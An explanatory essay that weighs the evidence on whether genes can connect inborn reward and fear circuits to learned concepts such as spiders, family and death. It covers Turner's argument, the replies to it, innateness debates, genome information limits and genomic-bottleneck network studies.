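# Can Genes Reach Learned Concepts? The Evidence on Inborn Reward Circuits in the Brain

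## The question and the brain systems it concerns

People react physically to things they could only have learned about. A person who hears "there's a spider behind you" may tense, hunch the shoulders and feel the heart speed up before turning round. This reaction is inherited, but a sentence in a language the listener had to learn has set it off. The idea of a spider is also learned. It is a learned concept, meaning a representation that forms during life, mostly in the outer part of the brain, from sights, pictures, stories and words. Some route in the brain must connect the concept to the reaction, and the question is how that route comes to exist and how much of it genes can lay down in advance. The same question arises for family, status and death, which people care about far more than spiders and which also seem to be learned.

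In the 2025 interview *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Dwarkesh Patel told the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone that he could see how a brain might learn that the sight of a spider is bad, since some inherited circuit reacts to the sight. But he asked how that reaction carries over to a spoken warning, which the brain was never taught to react to.

The question in its present form comes from a dispute among AI safety researchers. In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022), Alex Turner argued that genes cannot specify a circuit that detects when a person is thinking about death, because the concept will probably not form at a predictable place in the brain. Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that circuits for regulating the body are much older than the cortex, and that learned concepts become tied to those circuits through bodily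 signals. Turner agreed that he should have discussed the older circuits more, but asked whether anyone knew Kulveit's account to be a fact, and what evidence showed that genes have "meaningful access to abstract concepts".

### The parts of the brain involved

The cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain, holds most of what a person knows about the world, including whatever pattern of activity stands for "spider". Each patch of cortex may learn to predict some of its inputs from the others, a possibility Marblestone described to Patel while stressing that nobody knows. The striatum lies beneath the cortex, receives input from almost all of it, and helps to select actions according to how well they are likely to turn out.

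The amygdala is an almond-shaped cluster of neurons deep in each side of the brain. *Becoming Afraid* (BrainFacts) describes it as the brain's threat detector, which triggers the racing heart and sweaty palms of fright. Much of its work depends on learning. In the standard laboratory procedure, described by LeDoux (2014), an experimenter plays a neutral tone and then gives an animal a mild shock. Afterwards, the tone alone makes the animal freeze. The freezing is presumably inborn, but the connection to the tone is learned, and much of that change takes place in the amygdala. LeDoux wants his colleagues to stop calling this "fear conditioning", because freezing is a defensive response and the animal may or may not feel afraid. The same is true of the person who tenses.

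The hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, temperature and hormones, and takes part in mating, aggression and defence. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and controls breathing, heart rate and startle. The superior colliculus, near the top of the brainstem, receives signals directly from the eye and responds to motion, looming threats and face-like patterns without needing the cortex to process them first.

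Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety, groups the hypothalamus and brainstem together as the "Steering Subsystem", and the cortex, striatum, amygdala and several other regions as the "Learning Subsystem". A plainer name for the Steering Subsystem is the inherited control circuits, since genes largely set their wiring. Marblestone argues for this division in Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. His evidence includes a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. We would expect this if genes specify those regions in detail and leave the cortex to learn, but a count of cell types does not show what the cells do. The division is also not strict. Marblestone grants that the steering regions change somewhat with experience, and some properties of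 the cortex exist before any experience.

These parts let us trace some of the path a spider warning takes through the brain. A textbook diagram from Macmillan shows that a visible threat can reach the amygdala by a fast route through the thalamus, which relays sensory signals, or by a slower route through the visual cortex. The amygdala then signals to the hypothalamus and the lower brainstem, which alert the body. The fast route can carry a bang or a shriek, but it is little help with a spoken warning. Only a brain that has learned English can recognize that the sounds refer to a spider, so the cortex has to be involved.

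The brain also receives signals back from the body. It uses them to sense bodily states such as hunger, nausea, heartbeat and temperature, which is called interoception. Once the heart has sped up, signals about the change reach the cortex, and the pounding becomes part of what the person experiences and can learn from. Kulveit's proposal relies on this feedback from the body.

### Dopamine and reward prediction error

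Dopamine is a chemical that certain midbrain neurons release into the striatum and elsewhere. The activity of some of these neurons closely follows the reward prediction error, a quantity from learning theory that equals the reward received minus the reward the brain predicted.

Suppose a tone always comes before a sip of juice worth 1 unit, and the brain corrects its prediction by one fifth of each error. On the first trial the prediction is 0, so the error is 1 and the prediction rises to 0.2. On the second trial the error is 0.8 and the prediction rises to 0.36. After twenty trials the prediction is about 0.99 and the juice causes almost no error. The burst of dopamine now comes at the tone, because the tone is unexpected and predicts juice. If the experimenter withholds the juice, the error is close to −1 and the dopamine neurons briefly fire below their usual rate.

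The arithmetic starts with a reward value of 1 for juice, but doesn't explain why juice is rewarding before the animal has learned anything. That value comes from the inborn reward circuitry, the part of the inherited control circuits that makes some events rewarding or aversive without prior learning. It is easy to explain how this circuitry could respond to sugar on the tongue, but harder to explain how it could respond to winning a colleague's respect, because a brain has to learn what a colleague is. Reward also need not be the only teaching signal. Marblestone points out in Asterisk that the fruit fly has about twenty kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of its learning centre. A brain with many such signals could learn to predict a flinch or a burst of tears by the same kind of correction, with the reaction itself in place of the juice.

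### Why the older circuits are still there

A newborn animal must breathe, feed and withdraw from harm before it has learned anything. A mutation that removes a working circuit for breathing kills its carrier, whereas one that adds a connection to that circuit may do no damage and occasionally helps. Over many generations, this favours adding to existing circuits over replacing them. *Mammalian Brains Seen through the Lens of Evolution* (2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Neuroscience*, describes the result as a hierarchy in which many ancient circuits of the spinal cord and brainstem remain essential. On this account, the cortex affects behaviour only through its connections to evolutionarily older motor centres, so a learned concept in the cortex, such as that of a spider, could move a muscle only through those centres.

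This is easy to confuse with the popular but mistaken picture of the human brain as a reptile's brain with a mammal's brain stacked on top. The neuroscientist Paul MacLean, who originated that picture, divided the brain into three complexes that he thought arose one after another and, as Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain* recounts, still had separate minds of their own. But the basal ganglia, which include the striatum and which MacLean assigned to the reptilian layer, already existed in the earliest jawed fish. Reptiles also have the same major brain subdivisions as all other vertebrates, as Font notes in *Reptiles*. The psychology journal article *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* reports that specialists in the evolution of nervous systems discarded the layered story long ago, although introductory textbooks still teach it. Maria Tosches and her laboratory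 concluded from work on salamanders that even the cells of the mammalian cortex seem to be modified versions of ancient types, as Columbia University's *Not So Different, You and I* (2026) summarises.

The word "older" can therefore mislead. The first vertebrates already had a forerunner of the cortex, and at no point did a finished hypothalamus exist without a learning system. A more modest version of Kulveit's point still holds. Organisms regulated their internal state, found food and avoided danger before they had any neurons, and brains of every kind evolved in bodies that already did these things.

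### What "innate" can mean

Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, the founders of ethology, the study of animal behaviour, at first sharply distinguished innate from acquired behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), they counted a behaviour as innate if it had a constant form, was typical of the species, developed in animals reared alone, and appeared fully formed in animals that had had no chance to practise it. Their main tool was the deprivation experiment, in which a researcher might raise a songbird that never hears its own species sing. If the bird still produces the normal song, the song counts as innate.

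The American psychologist Daniel Lehrman attacked this reasoning in 1953. He accepted, as *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* explains, that inexperienced animals show behaviour typical of their species, but he denied that the behaviour lies ready-made in the genes. Every behaviour develops, and removing one kind of experience leaves many others in place. For example, a newly hatched chick pecks without instruction, yet the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo had traced pecking to movements the embryo makes inside the egg. The songbird experiment therefore shows that hearing the song is unnecessary for that bird's development, but leaves open whether other experience is needed. Tinbergen came to agree, and wrote in 1963 that such experiments can only show which features of the environment had no influence.

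Lorenz kept the word "innate" but changed its meaning, proposing in 1965 that it describes information. A labourer develops calluses where tools rub the hand, but an ostrich hatches with calluses already in place where its legs will press on the ground. The chick has not yet sat on anything, so the match between its calluses and the places that will need them must come from natural selection. Many cognitive scientists also still use the concept of innateness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* treats it as in good standing for that reason.

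Turner cited Lehrman's critique when he lowered the probability he gave to genes accessing several interesting mental events from 8% to 3%, but the critique supports that change less than the citation suggests. Lehrman warned against ending an investigation with the word "innate". That warning does not establish which circuits can develop, and it applies to all inherited circuits, including the simple detectors that Turner accepts.

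A more useful distinction is between instructive and permissive experience. Experience is instructive when its content determines what the animal learns, as when a child who hears French learns French. It is permissive when it merely lets an already specified structure mature. *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence on the development...* (Roy, Christie and colleagues, 2018) reviews a case in ferrets where the two can be distinguished. Neurons in the ferret's visual cortex respond to lines of a particular tilt as soon as the eyes open, even in animals kept in the dark. They come to favour one direction of movement over its opposite only after visual experience, and ferrets that spend the critical weeks in darkness never acquire this preference.

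After inexperienced ferrets watched a pattern move back and forth for a few hours, their neurons came to prefer one direction of movement. The pattern moved equally in both directions, so it could not have determined which one a neuron preferred. The neurons came to prefer the direction towards which their neighbourhood had already leaned very slightly. When the experimenters showed movement in one direction only, neurons with the opposite leaning did not switch. Even activating the cortex with light, in no particular pattern, brought out direction selectivity. Roy and colleagues conclude that the experience is largely permissive, although neurons in areas with no clear leaning did pick up some preference for the direction shown.

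An animal can thus need experience to develop a trait without learning the trait's content from that experience. If a child raised without spiders did not fear them, we would still not know whether encounters with spiders supply the content of the fear or only allow a prepared circuit to mature.

### Four kinds of access

The claim that "the genome has access to a concept" can mean at least four things, and the spider serves to illustrate each.

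Genes might supply a *cue detector*, an inherited circuit that responds to a simple sensory pattern. In his interview with Patel, Marblestone gives the example of something small, dark and high in contrast moving fast towards the body. A circuit fed by the superior colliculus could turn that pattern into a flinch. Turner does not object, because the cells that carry signals out of the eye are in genetically predictable places, and he suggests a detector for cute faces as another possibility. A cue detector can work without a concept of a spider. It may well respond to a harmless drifting scrap of brown fuzz, which sets off a full fear response in an anecdote from Michigan State University's *Emotions*. It would not respond directly to the spoken warning, which contains no small dark shape.

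A *trained link* goes further by connecting an inborn response to a learned concept. Suppose the cue detector makes a child flinch at a real spider. Neurons in the amygdala receive input from the cortex and use the flinch as a teaching signal to learn which cortical activity tends to come before it. The cortical pattern for "spider" is active when the child sees a spider, and later when the child reads about one or hears the word, so a connection learned from seeing spiders also works for reading and hearing about them. This was Marblestone's answer to Patel. Genes specify the flinch, the teaching signal and roughly where the learning happens, while experience links the flinch to the concept of a spider.

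The difficulty is that many concepts are active at once. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes discusses someone who sees a spider land on a friend in a dark basement, or on an old exercise bike. A critic expects this person to become more afraid of spiders and perhaps of dark corners, but certainly not of friends or exercise bikes. Byrnes suspects that the person does develop some visceral reaction to the friend or the bike, though "scared of the bike" would describe it badly.

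A *direct pointer* would be inherited wiring that responds to a learned concept with no learned connection in between. It would have to locate the right neurons in every brain, even though one child learns about spiders in a garden and another from a picture book. If such wiring existed for spiders, a child who knew them only from a cheerful picture book, and had never flinched at one or seen anyone else flinch, should still tense at the warning. That reaction would only suggest a direct pointer, because a trained link for "things that bite" could extend to spiders as soon as the child learned that spiders bite.

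The last possibility is an *inborn concept*, an abstract representation that doesn't have to be learned from experience. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke have proposed inborn knowledge of objects, agents, numbers and space. An inborn concept of a spider would cover more than a cue detector does, because it would apply to still spiders as well as moving ones. If it also developed in a predictable place, genes could connect it to a fear reaction as easily as they connect the eye to the superior colliculus, and the problem of finding it would disappear.

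Some evidence about spiders and similar dangers fits several of these possibilities. Ohman and Mineka, who argue for an evolved "fear module", observe that people come to fear predators and heights more readily than weapons or motorcycles, although they meet the modern dangers more often. An inborn concept would explain the difference, but so would a cue detector that only draws a child's attention to certain shapes, with trained links accounting for the rest.

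Much of the disagreement between Turner and Kulveit looks different once these meanings are separated. Turner denies direct pointers, but he accepts cue detectors and expects genes to shape what people value indirectly. Kulveit says that genes can "access" many beliefs and mental models, but in the mechanism he describes, the cortex learns to predict bodily signals that inherited circuits produce. That is mostly a trained link. In his first comment on the post, he said it was unclear whether to call this direct or indirect. To that extent, they disagree about terminology and both can be right.

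Kulveit and Turner still disagree about how far trained links extend. Kulveit thinks that bodily signals let genes point to sex or love of family "relatively easily", but Turner has seen no evidence to justify that confidence. The answer depends on how specific the inherited signals are and how reliably people come to connect the same concepts to them in ordinary life. It also depends on whether any of the concepts are inborn, because Turner's argument is about concepts whose location in the brain cannot be predicted from genes.

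## The argument that genes cannot locate learned concepts

Turner's argument begins with a problem in building AI. Suppose engineers want a system that values trees. They expect it to form a fairly human concept of a tree during training, and they want to reward it according to how many trees it believes there are. But they have to write the reward rule before training, when nobody can tell which parts of the network will represent trees, or in what form. Turner claims that the same difficulty applies to genes. A person's genome is complete at conception, years before the person forms a concept of death, so it cannot specify in advance which neurons will represent that concept.

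### The premises

The argument rests on three claims. First, the cortex starts out close to random and learns its contents. Second, people's brains therefore differ in where and how they encode a concept, and Turner notes that even the broad area for processing language varies. Third, an inherited circuit can respond to a concept only if it connects to the neurons that encode it, so genes would have to determine where that connection goes before the person learns the concept. If all three claims are right, genes cannot build a circuit that detects thoughts of death.

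Turner uses "detector" to mean a circuit that fires when a person is thinking about death and not otherwise. He accepts that genes help produce the whole adult brain, including its concept of death, much as engineers help produce a network's concept of a tree by choosing the training method and the data. But the engineers can't tell from those choices where in the network the concept ended up.

Turner gives a long list of things that he thinks no inherited circuit can detect, including thoughts about one's family, gaining power or cheating on a partner, and the belief that someone else has higher status. He also thinks genes could not detect the suspicion that someone is running a scam and link it to a wish to punish them. The list also includes errors of reasoning, such as the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people persist with a bad project because they have already spent money on it. Turner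 had previously pictured inherited circuits detecting some of these things, for example by responding to thoughts about helping friends with reward.

Turner still allows for inborn detectors that work on sensory inputs, such as the one for cute faces. Otherwise, he expects genes to supply fairly simple machinery: the overall layout of the learning systems, the signals that train them, and settings such as how fast each region learns. Values and biases would then have to come from learning, and he admits that this left him puzzled about why nearly everyone ends up caring about other people.

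Death may be less puzzling than that. One commenter who sided with Turner pointed out that death is bad for almost everything else a person wants. He would also hate for his arm to turn into a balloon animal, though evolution never prepared him for that. Someone who wants to see their children grow up, and knows that the dead see nothing, has a reason to avoid dying even without a circuit that detects the thought of death. This explains why people would choose to stay alive, but not why the thought of death can make the heart race. It also takes the other wants for granted, including love of one's children, which is on Turner's list too.

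### The three-way choice and the percentages

Turner argues that at least one of three possibilities must be true. The first is that the genome has already solved the problem of finding learned concepts in the brain, and engineers can solve it in a network. The second is that the genome has solved it in a way that engineers cannot copy. The third, which is Turner's own view, is that genes cannot directly reach "the vast majority" of interesting thoughts and concepts.

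Whether engineers could copy the solution matters for AI but doesn't affect what happens in a brain. For the brain, the question is whether genes reach most of these concepts or only a few. Even if genes miss "the vast majority" of them, they might still reach family, status and death, which are the concepts people most want to know about.

One commenter took roughly this position, arguing that crude inherited proxies probably reach about half the items, including power, scams, family and status. Turner replied that he got stuck whenever he tried to say what such a proxy could be. It would have to attach to the learned concept of being cheated reliably enough to explain how much people care about punishing cheats.

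Turner first gave a probability of less than 4% to the idea that evolution had produced a circuit for checking whether a person is thinking about other people. After talking to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, he put the chance that the genome accesses "several interesting mental events" at about 8%, which he described as a rise from 4%. On 29 August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of Lehrman's critique of the word "innate".

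These figures are judgements, and they do not all concern the same claim, since the original one was about a single circuit and the later ones are about several mental events. Turner does not say which of Ngo's points persuaded him. In the comments he explained that no proposed mechanism seemed likely to work, but that he had allowed for evolution's many attempts and for clever solutions he had not thought of. The drop from 8% to 3% is harder to justify, because it requires evidence nearly three times as likely if genes lack this access as if they have it, and Lehrman's critique is much weaker than that.

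### What "directly" means

Quintin Pope, who had discussed the idea with Turner before publication, told one commenter that the post allowed for genetic influence on preferences, but only by roundabout methods. Ngo answered that words such as "inaccessible" and "intractable" were too strong for such a complicated subject and would probably mislead. He added that people might differ over what counts as a roundabout method and what counts as direct specification, and that he could not tell whether he disagreed with Turner and Pope or only with their wording.

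Turner defended the title. He had considered writing that values "seem" inaccessible but kept the stronger wording because he believed it, although he knew it presented an inference as a fact. Elsewhere in the comments, he said he did not think it "literally impossible" for the genome to access the concept of death. Ngo was right about the wording, because "inaccessible" is too strong for something Turner considers possible but unlikely.

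Turner's definition of a detector also makes his conclusion easier to reach, because it covers only perfect detectors, so his argument doesn't rule out imperfect ones. For example, a circuit that fires during 70% of a person's thoughts about family and 10% of other thoughts would fail the definition, because it sometimes misses and often fires at the wrong time. But if it released reward whenever it fired, thoughts about family would bring reward seven times as often as other thoughts, and natural selection could favor such a circuit.

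Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, asked what "directly specified" meant. She argued that if human brains reliably converge on a certain algorithm, then genes effectively specify it. Turner replied that he thinks people reliably learn the edge-detecting neurons in their visual cortex, much as artificial vision networks learn to detect curves without anyone building the detectors in. He does not call such reliable learning direct specification, and he wished he had made this clearer in the post.

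Kosoy replied that "directly specified" is not well defined. She suggested treating development as a function that takes a genome and an environment and returns a brain. One can then pick a property of the brain, such as whether the person fears death, and ask how much mutual information it shares with the genes and how much with the environment. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

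If half the people in a group speak French and half speak Japanese, it takes one bit to say which language a given person speaks, and knowing where the person grew up supplies nearly all of it. The person's DNA also supplies nearly all of it, because ancestry differs between France and Japan, even though no gene is responsible for speaking French. The measure also gives zero for anything that everyone shares. All living people have hearts, so there is no uncertainty for their genes to reduce, and the same would be true of a fear of death if everyone had it. To avoid both problems, the calculation would have to let genes and environments vary independently and include genomes that no human has ever had. Kosoy also suggested comparing how hard it is to change the property by altering genes with how hard it is to change it by altering the environment, which is closer to an experiment someone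 could run.

Kosoy's measure concerns how much an outcome depends on genes, while Turner's argument concerns how genes produce it. A learned link that forms in every normal childhood could score as high on Kosoy's measure as a direct pointer would. Even if Turner is right that no inherited circuit detects thoughts of family, genes could still largely determine that people will love their families.

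### How well the premises hold

Turner says in a footnote that his conclusion could hold even if the cortex did not learn from scratch. Many neuroscientists would dispute the claim that it does. Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and that animals learn quickly because their brains are already highly structured at birth.

One of Zador's examples nevertheless supports Turner's argument. The hippocampus, a structure folded beneath the cortex, contains place cells, each of which becomes active when the animal enters a particular spot. Young rats form a map of these spots the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is inborn. But which cell represents which spot is learned, and it changes whenever the rat enters a new environment. If genes wired a fear circuit to one place cell, the rat would be afraid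 of the corner of one box and the middle of another. So a learning region can inherit plenty of structure without storing what it learns in cells that genes could specify in advance.

The claim that concepts form in unpredictable places is partly right, but the general region can be fairly predictable. Humans and other primates have a specific area of cortex for perceiving faces, and Zador notes that people who lose it have lasting trouble with faces. Knowing the region still leaves most of the search undone. In a cortex of 10 billion neurons, picking out one requires about 33 bits of information. If the right neurons reliably lie within a region that makes up 1% of the cortex, that supplies fewer than 7 of those bits and leaves more than 26. The brain presumably uses many neurons for each concept, so these numbers only illustrate the scale of the problem. A connection to the whole region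 could respond to faces in general but could not single out "my sister".

Faces are also easier for genes to locate than a concept like death, because they are seen and share a common arrangement, while death has no typical appearance. Turner adds that the brains of people born blind are organized so differently that even the relative positions of concepts are unreliable.

The claim that a circuit needs an address is the weakest of the three. A developing brain can also select connections by the neurons' activity, which is how a trained link forms wherever in the cortex the concept lies. Another commenter suggested that genes could encode a few examples of a concept and connect to whichever neurons respond to them most strongly. Turner accepts that connections can form through learning, but does not count them as direct access. His premise therefore holds for direct pointers almost by definition,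 but does not rule out trained links.

### Counting the bits

A common argument for Turner's conclusion is that the genome is too small to describe the brain. DNA has four letters, so each base pair can carry two bits, and the genome's 3.2 billion base pairs can carry 6.4 billion bits, or 0.8 gigabytes. Khan and Venkatesan report in *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* that the adult brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons.

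A list of the brain's connections could go through the neurons one at a time and name the target of every synapse. Picking one target out of 86 billion neurons takes log₂(86,000,000,000), or about 36 bits. A list of 10¹⁴ synapses would therefore take 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, more than 560,000 times what the genome can hold.

Other estimates lead to the same conclusion. Zador uses slightly rounder numbers and calls the shortfall at least six orders of magnitude, although his own figures give a factor of roughly 600,000. *Lost in translation*, an article about how far brains differ between people, allows only one bit per synapse and still gets a gap of about 17,000 to one. The genome's capacity for wiring brains must also be well below 6.4 billion bits. Barely 2% of human DNA consists of genes, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI*. Other stretches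 help switch genes on and off, but biologists are still working out which ones and how. Even the marbled lungfish's genome, which is more than 40 times the size of a human's, would fall short by a factor of about 14,000.

The small worm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has 302 neurons, and a complete table of which ones connect to which needs about 90,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits, so it could in principle store the worm's entire wiring diagram. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

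The human genome is too small to contain a diagram of every connection in the brain, but it can contain rules, and a short rule can wire a brain of any size. For example, "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid whether there are a hundred neurons or a hundred billion. Other rules can produce more interesting networks, and the genome's size does not limit how useful a short rule might be.

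The count also doesn't show that genes lack room for a few pointers to concepts. Suppose that a fear circuit needed connections to 1,000 particular neurons in the cortex. Storing their addresses would take 36,000 bits, or 4.5 kilobytes, which is less than one part in 100,000 of the genome's capacity. An address is useful in the worm because the neuron there does the same job in every individual, whereas in the human cortex the same address might lead to "death" in one person and "Tuesday" in another. Turner's argument depends on this variation between people, so a larger genome would not weaken it.

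*Lost in translation* draws a broader conclusion from the shortage of bits, that much of the brain's functional architecture cannot be the same in everyone. If that is right, it would support Turner's claim that people encode concepts differently. But a small genome can produce large structures that are identical in everyone, as the grid shows. Shared experience can also make brains alike. The article considers environments too variable to do much of this, but every child grows up with gravity, solid objects and at least some human contact.

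### Networks built from a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) used artificial neural networks to test how much ability a short set of wiring rules can provide. A large network performed a task, and a much smaller one represented the genome. Each neuron in the large network had a label made of binary digits, which stood for the presence or absence of certain molecules. The small network took the labels of two neurons and returned the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair produced the whole large network.

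To find a good "genome", the researchers trained the large network briefly on its task and then trained the small network to reproduce the resulting connections. They used its imperfect copy as the starting point for the next round, and for one task they repeated this 500 times. The aim was to minimize

J = E₀(G) + γH(G),

where E₀ is the large network's error before it has any training of its own, H is the size of the genome G, and γ sets how much size matters compared with error. In practice they fixed the size and reduced the error as far as they could.

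| Task | Size of the large network | Compression | Performance before any training | Performance after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 636,010 parameters | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Recognizing handwritten digits | 636,010 parameters | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Sorting small photographs into ten categories | about 1.4 million parameters | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
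| Playing the video game BeamRider | 3.3 million parameters | about 3,500-fold | close to the trained level | the comparison level |
| Making a simulated cheetah run | not given | 4.9-fold | close to the trained level | the comparison level |

Guessing would give 10% on both recognition tasks. When the researchers shuffled the digit network's connections, its performance before training fell to 10%, so that performance depended on how the connections were arranged and not only on their overall range of strengths.

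The compressed networks did not always help with new tasks. When Shuvaev and colleagues trained a network built to recognize digits to recognize clothing, it learned more slowly than a network that started from random connections. Transfer from photographs to pictures of house numbers worked better. Passing on the first two layers, which process simple visual features, sped up learning, while passing on only the last two, which are closer to the final categories, slowed it down. In these networks at least, inheriting early sensory processing was more useful than inheriting the layers closer to particular categories.

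These results should raise our estimate of what a cue detector can do. The digit recognizer that scored 94% needed a "genome" of only 1,973 numbers, which at 32 bits each would take up about one hundred-thousandth of the human genome's capacity. Handwritten threes vary a good deal, so a detector that picks them out directly from pixels is far more capable than one for small dark moving shapes. Based on storage alone, the human genome could hold many detectors of this quality.

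But none of the networks had to find a learned concept. Each pixel of the image arrived at a known place, and each of the ten digits had an output neuron with a fixed label, so the small network could learn which connections belonged between them. An experiment that tested Turner's problem would need large networks that each formed concepts from their own experience, in places that varied between networks. The same small genome would then have to connect a fear circuit to the right concept in each one.

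The simulations also had an advantage over evolution, because the large network's training fed back into the genome, as if children inherited what their parents had learned. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic. Their compression was also much smaller than the factor of more than 500,000 in the human case, although they calculate that larger networks should allow more compression.

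Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to memory in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. Their networks received a stream of ones and zeros. One task was to report whether the last few digits contained an odd or even number of ones, and the other was to report whether the latest digit matched an earlier one. The researchers started with a single module of 20 to 80 neurons. Each time the network passed 98% accuracy, they added a copy of the module and extended the memory the task required by one step, eventually reaching 40 steps.

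With modules of 80 neurons, a network that reached 40 steps would have about 243,000 connections between modules. When Hamidi and colleagues trained such connections one by one, the number of trainable values rose with every module they added, but it stayed almost constant when a small network generated the connections. The generated connections were also highly repetitive. Two to four basic patterns reproduced 90% of their structure across modules, compared with 21 to 26 for individually trained connections. Among networks with smaller modules, those with generated connections also coped better with random damage.

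The researchers trained everything with standard machine-learning methods and did not simulate evolution. The small network generated only the connections between modules. The large network learned the rest through training, including the connections that read the answer from each module's activity. If we compare the modules to a learning cortex, these readout connections correspond to a link between a concept and a reaction, and here too they had to be learned.

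With labels like those in these models, 37 yes-or-no markers would be enough to distinguish each of 86 billion neurons. But real neurons of the same type share many of their molecules, so a growing nerve fibre may be unable to tell them apart chemically. This partly supports Marblestone's argument from the 2023 mouse study, since a greater variety of cell types in the steering regions would let genes specify wiring more exactly there than in the cortex. The support is limited because cells may also be of different types because they release different hormones, and because position can distinguish cells that are chemically alike. Even if every neuron in the cortex had a unique molecular label, genes could use it only to find the cell, and experience would still determine whether that cell had anything to do with death.

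## Proposed ways for inherited circuits to reach learned concepts

If molecular labels can't guide a growing nerve fibre to the neurons that stand for death, the connection has to depend on what those neurons do. Several proposals describe how this could happen, and Byrnes's essay *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022, revised 2025) gives a useful standard for judging them. Suppose Byrnes's acquaintance Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks he is stupid, and the remark stings. If Turner is right, genes cannot have wired the right neurons to the sting in advance. But saying that the brain learns the connection explains little unless the proposal also identifies the signal that corrects the learning when it goes wrong. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem, after the puzzle of how symbols inside a thinking system come to refer to anything outside it.

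### A crude detector that hands over to a learned one

Jacob Cannell, replying to Turner's post, argued that evolution had to solve this problem every time it attached a learning system to an older circuit. He calls the general solution "proxy matching". Genes build a simple detector that responds roughly to the thing that matters. During some critical phase of learning, the detector tends to be active at the same time as one particular learned representation. The inherited circuit connects to that representation, which gradually replaces the detector. The detector can be less accurate than its replacement, as long as it picks out the right representation from those that exist at that stage.

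Cannell's main example is imprinting, in which a newly hatched bird attaches itself to a large moving thing nearby, normally its mother. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* works out the steps a gosling's brain might need:

1. Genes set aside a learning circuit that receives visual information and sends its output along a fixed line to the inherited control circuits.
2. Between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a simple image processor in the optic tectum, the bird's version of the superior colliculus, responds to anything vaguely like a mother.
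3. Each response trains the learning circuit to react to whatever the gosling is looking at.
4. After those hours the error signal stays at zero, so the circuit keeps reacting to that one goose.
5. The control circuits reward the gosling for being near whatever makes the learning circuit react.

The fixed output line avoids Turner's problem. Genes specify the location of the output, so they do not have to specify which neurons will hold the mother's appearance. Byrnes admits that he has not read the imprinting literature deeply, so his sketch shows only that such a circuit is possible.

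Turner did not see how Cannell's proposal would reliably locate learned concepts in a human brain. He told another commenter that imprinting involves no abstract concept because it relies on things an animal can sense directly. He is right that being cheated, unlike a mother goose, has no particular look or sound. But a gosling comes to prefer one individual goose, whose appearance is not encoded in its genome. Imprinting therefore does show an inherited reaction attaching to something learned, although the learned thing is still a visible object.

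Cannell chains several matches together to get from visible objects to situations. In his account of jealousy, attraction first attaches to a person through cues such as body shape, and attention then keeps returning to that person. Other detectors respond to gaze, smiles, laughter and touch. Together, these detect when the person one desires is attracted to someone else. Cannell thinks this explains why people get angry at inanimate objects but are seldom jealous of them. A chain is more likely to fail than a single match. If each of three steps works in 90% of people, all three work in only 73%, unless later learning corrects the mistakes.

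Cannell suggests that the brain estimates kinship from how much of the cortex it uses to model a person. That amount would depend on familiarity, and the people a child knows best are usually relatives. This proxy is more interesting than a visual one because it is a property of the learned representation, but Cannell does not explain how an inherited circuit would measure it. Another commenter suggested a simpler mechanism, in which the brain stores the face a child sees most often in early life and links it to reward. Someone replied that genes could do this, but doubted that it would find the concept of family. That seems correct, though a child's love for the particular people around them is already much of what we wanted to explain.

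A commenter who favoured proxies pointed out that in imprinting, the inherited circuit might become connected to the learned representation, as Cannell says, or the crude detector might only ever release reward, and the brain might form the representation because it helps in getting more. Disabling the crude detector after the critical period could distinguish the two. The attachment should survive if Cannell is right, because the learned representation has taken over the detector's role, but fade if the detector was supplying all the reward. Cannell's account also predicts that a substitute mother will redirect the attachment during the critical period and have much less effect later. Experiments on young birds can test this.

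### A concept specified by examples

A crude detector depends on the environment to provide an example, such as a mother. The commenter mentioned earlier suggested that genes could encode examples of a concept instead. This would be an extensional definition, which lists cases that fall under a concept rather than stating a rule. In his deliberately simple-minded illustration, genes encode a handful of tree pictures, and once the brain has matured, a circuit connects to whichever neuron responds most strongly to all of them. He did not expect genes to store literal pictures, and he allowed other kinds of constraint, such as how a concept behaves over time.

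A few examples could greatly narrow the search. If the cortex has 10 billion neurons and each example activates a random 1% of them, only about one neuron (10,000,000,000 × 0.01⁵) would respond to all of five examples. Real pictures of trees would help much less, because they have more than trees in common. Neurons that respond to green things, upright things or the outdoors could also respond to every picture. Excluding them would take counterexamples, such as a lawn and a lamp post, but the full list could still be short.

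Death is harder to reach. The commenter suggested picking it out as the thing that follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves others unable to do anything. But illness and dreamless sleep are also concepts, and Turner replied that genes can't reach many of these either. Genes would have to reach "illness" before they could use it to reach "death". The proposal also lacks a way for the brain to present inherited examples to its own cortex.

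Quintin Pope objected that human concepts vary too much for this to work, since cultures have very different notions of death. He added that adults often have to tell children that death is bad and that a dead person is not just asleep or far away. He argued that if genes had attached an aversion to the concept, children should acquire the aversion as soon as they understood death.

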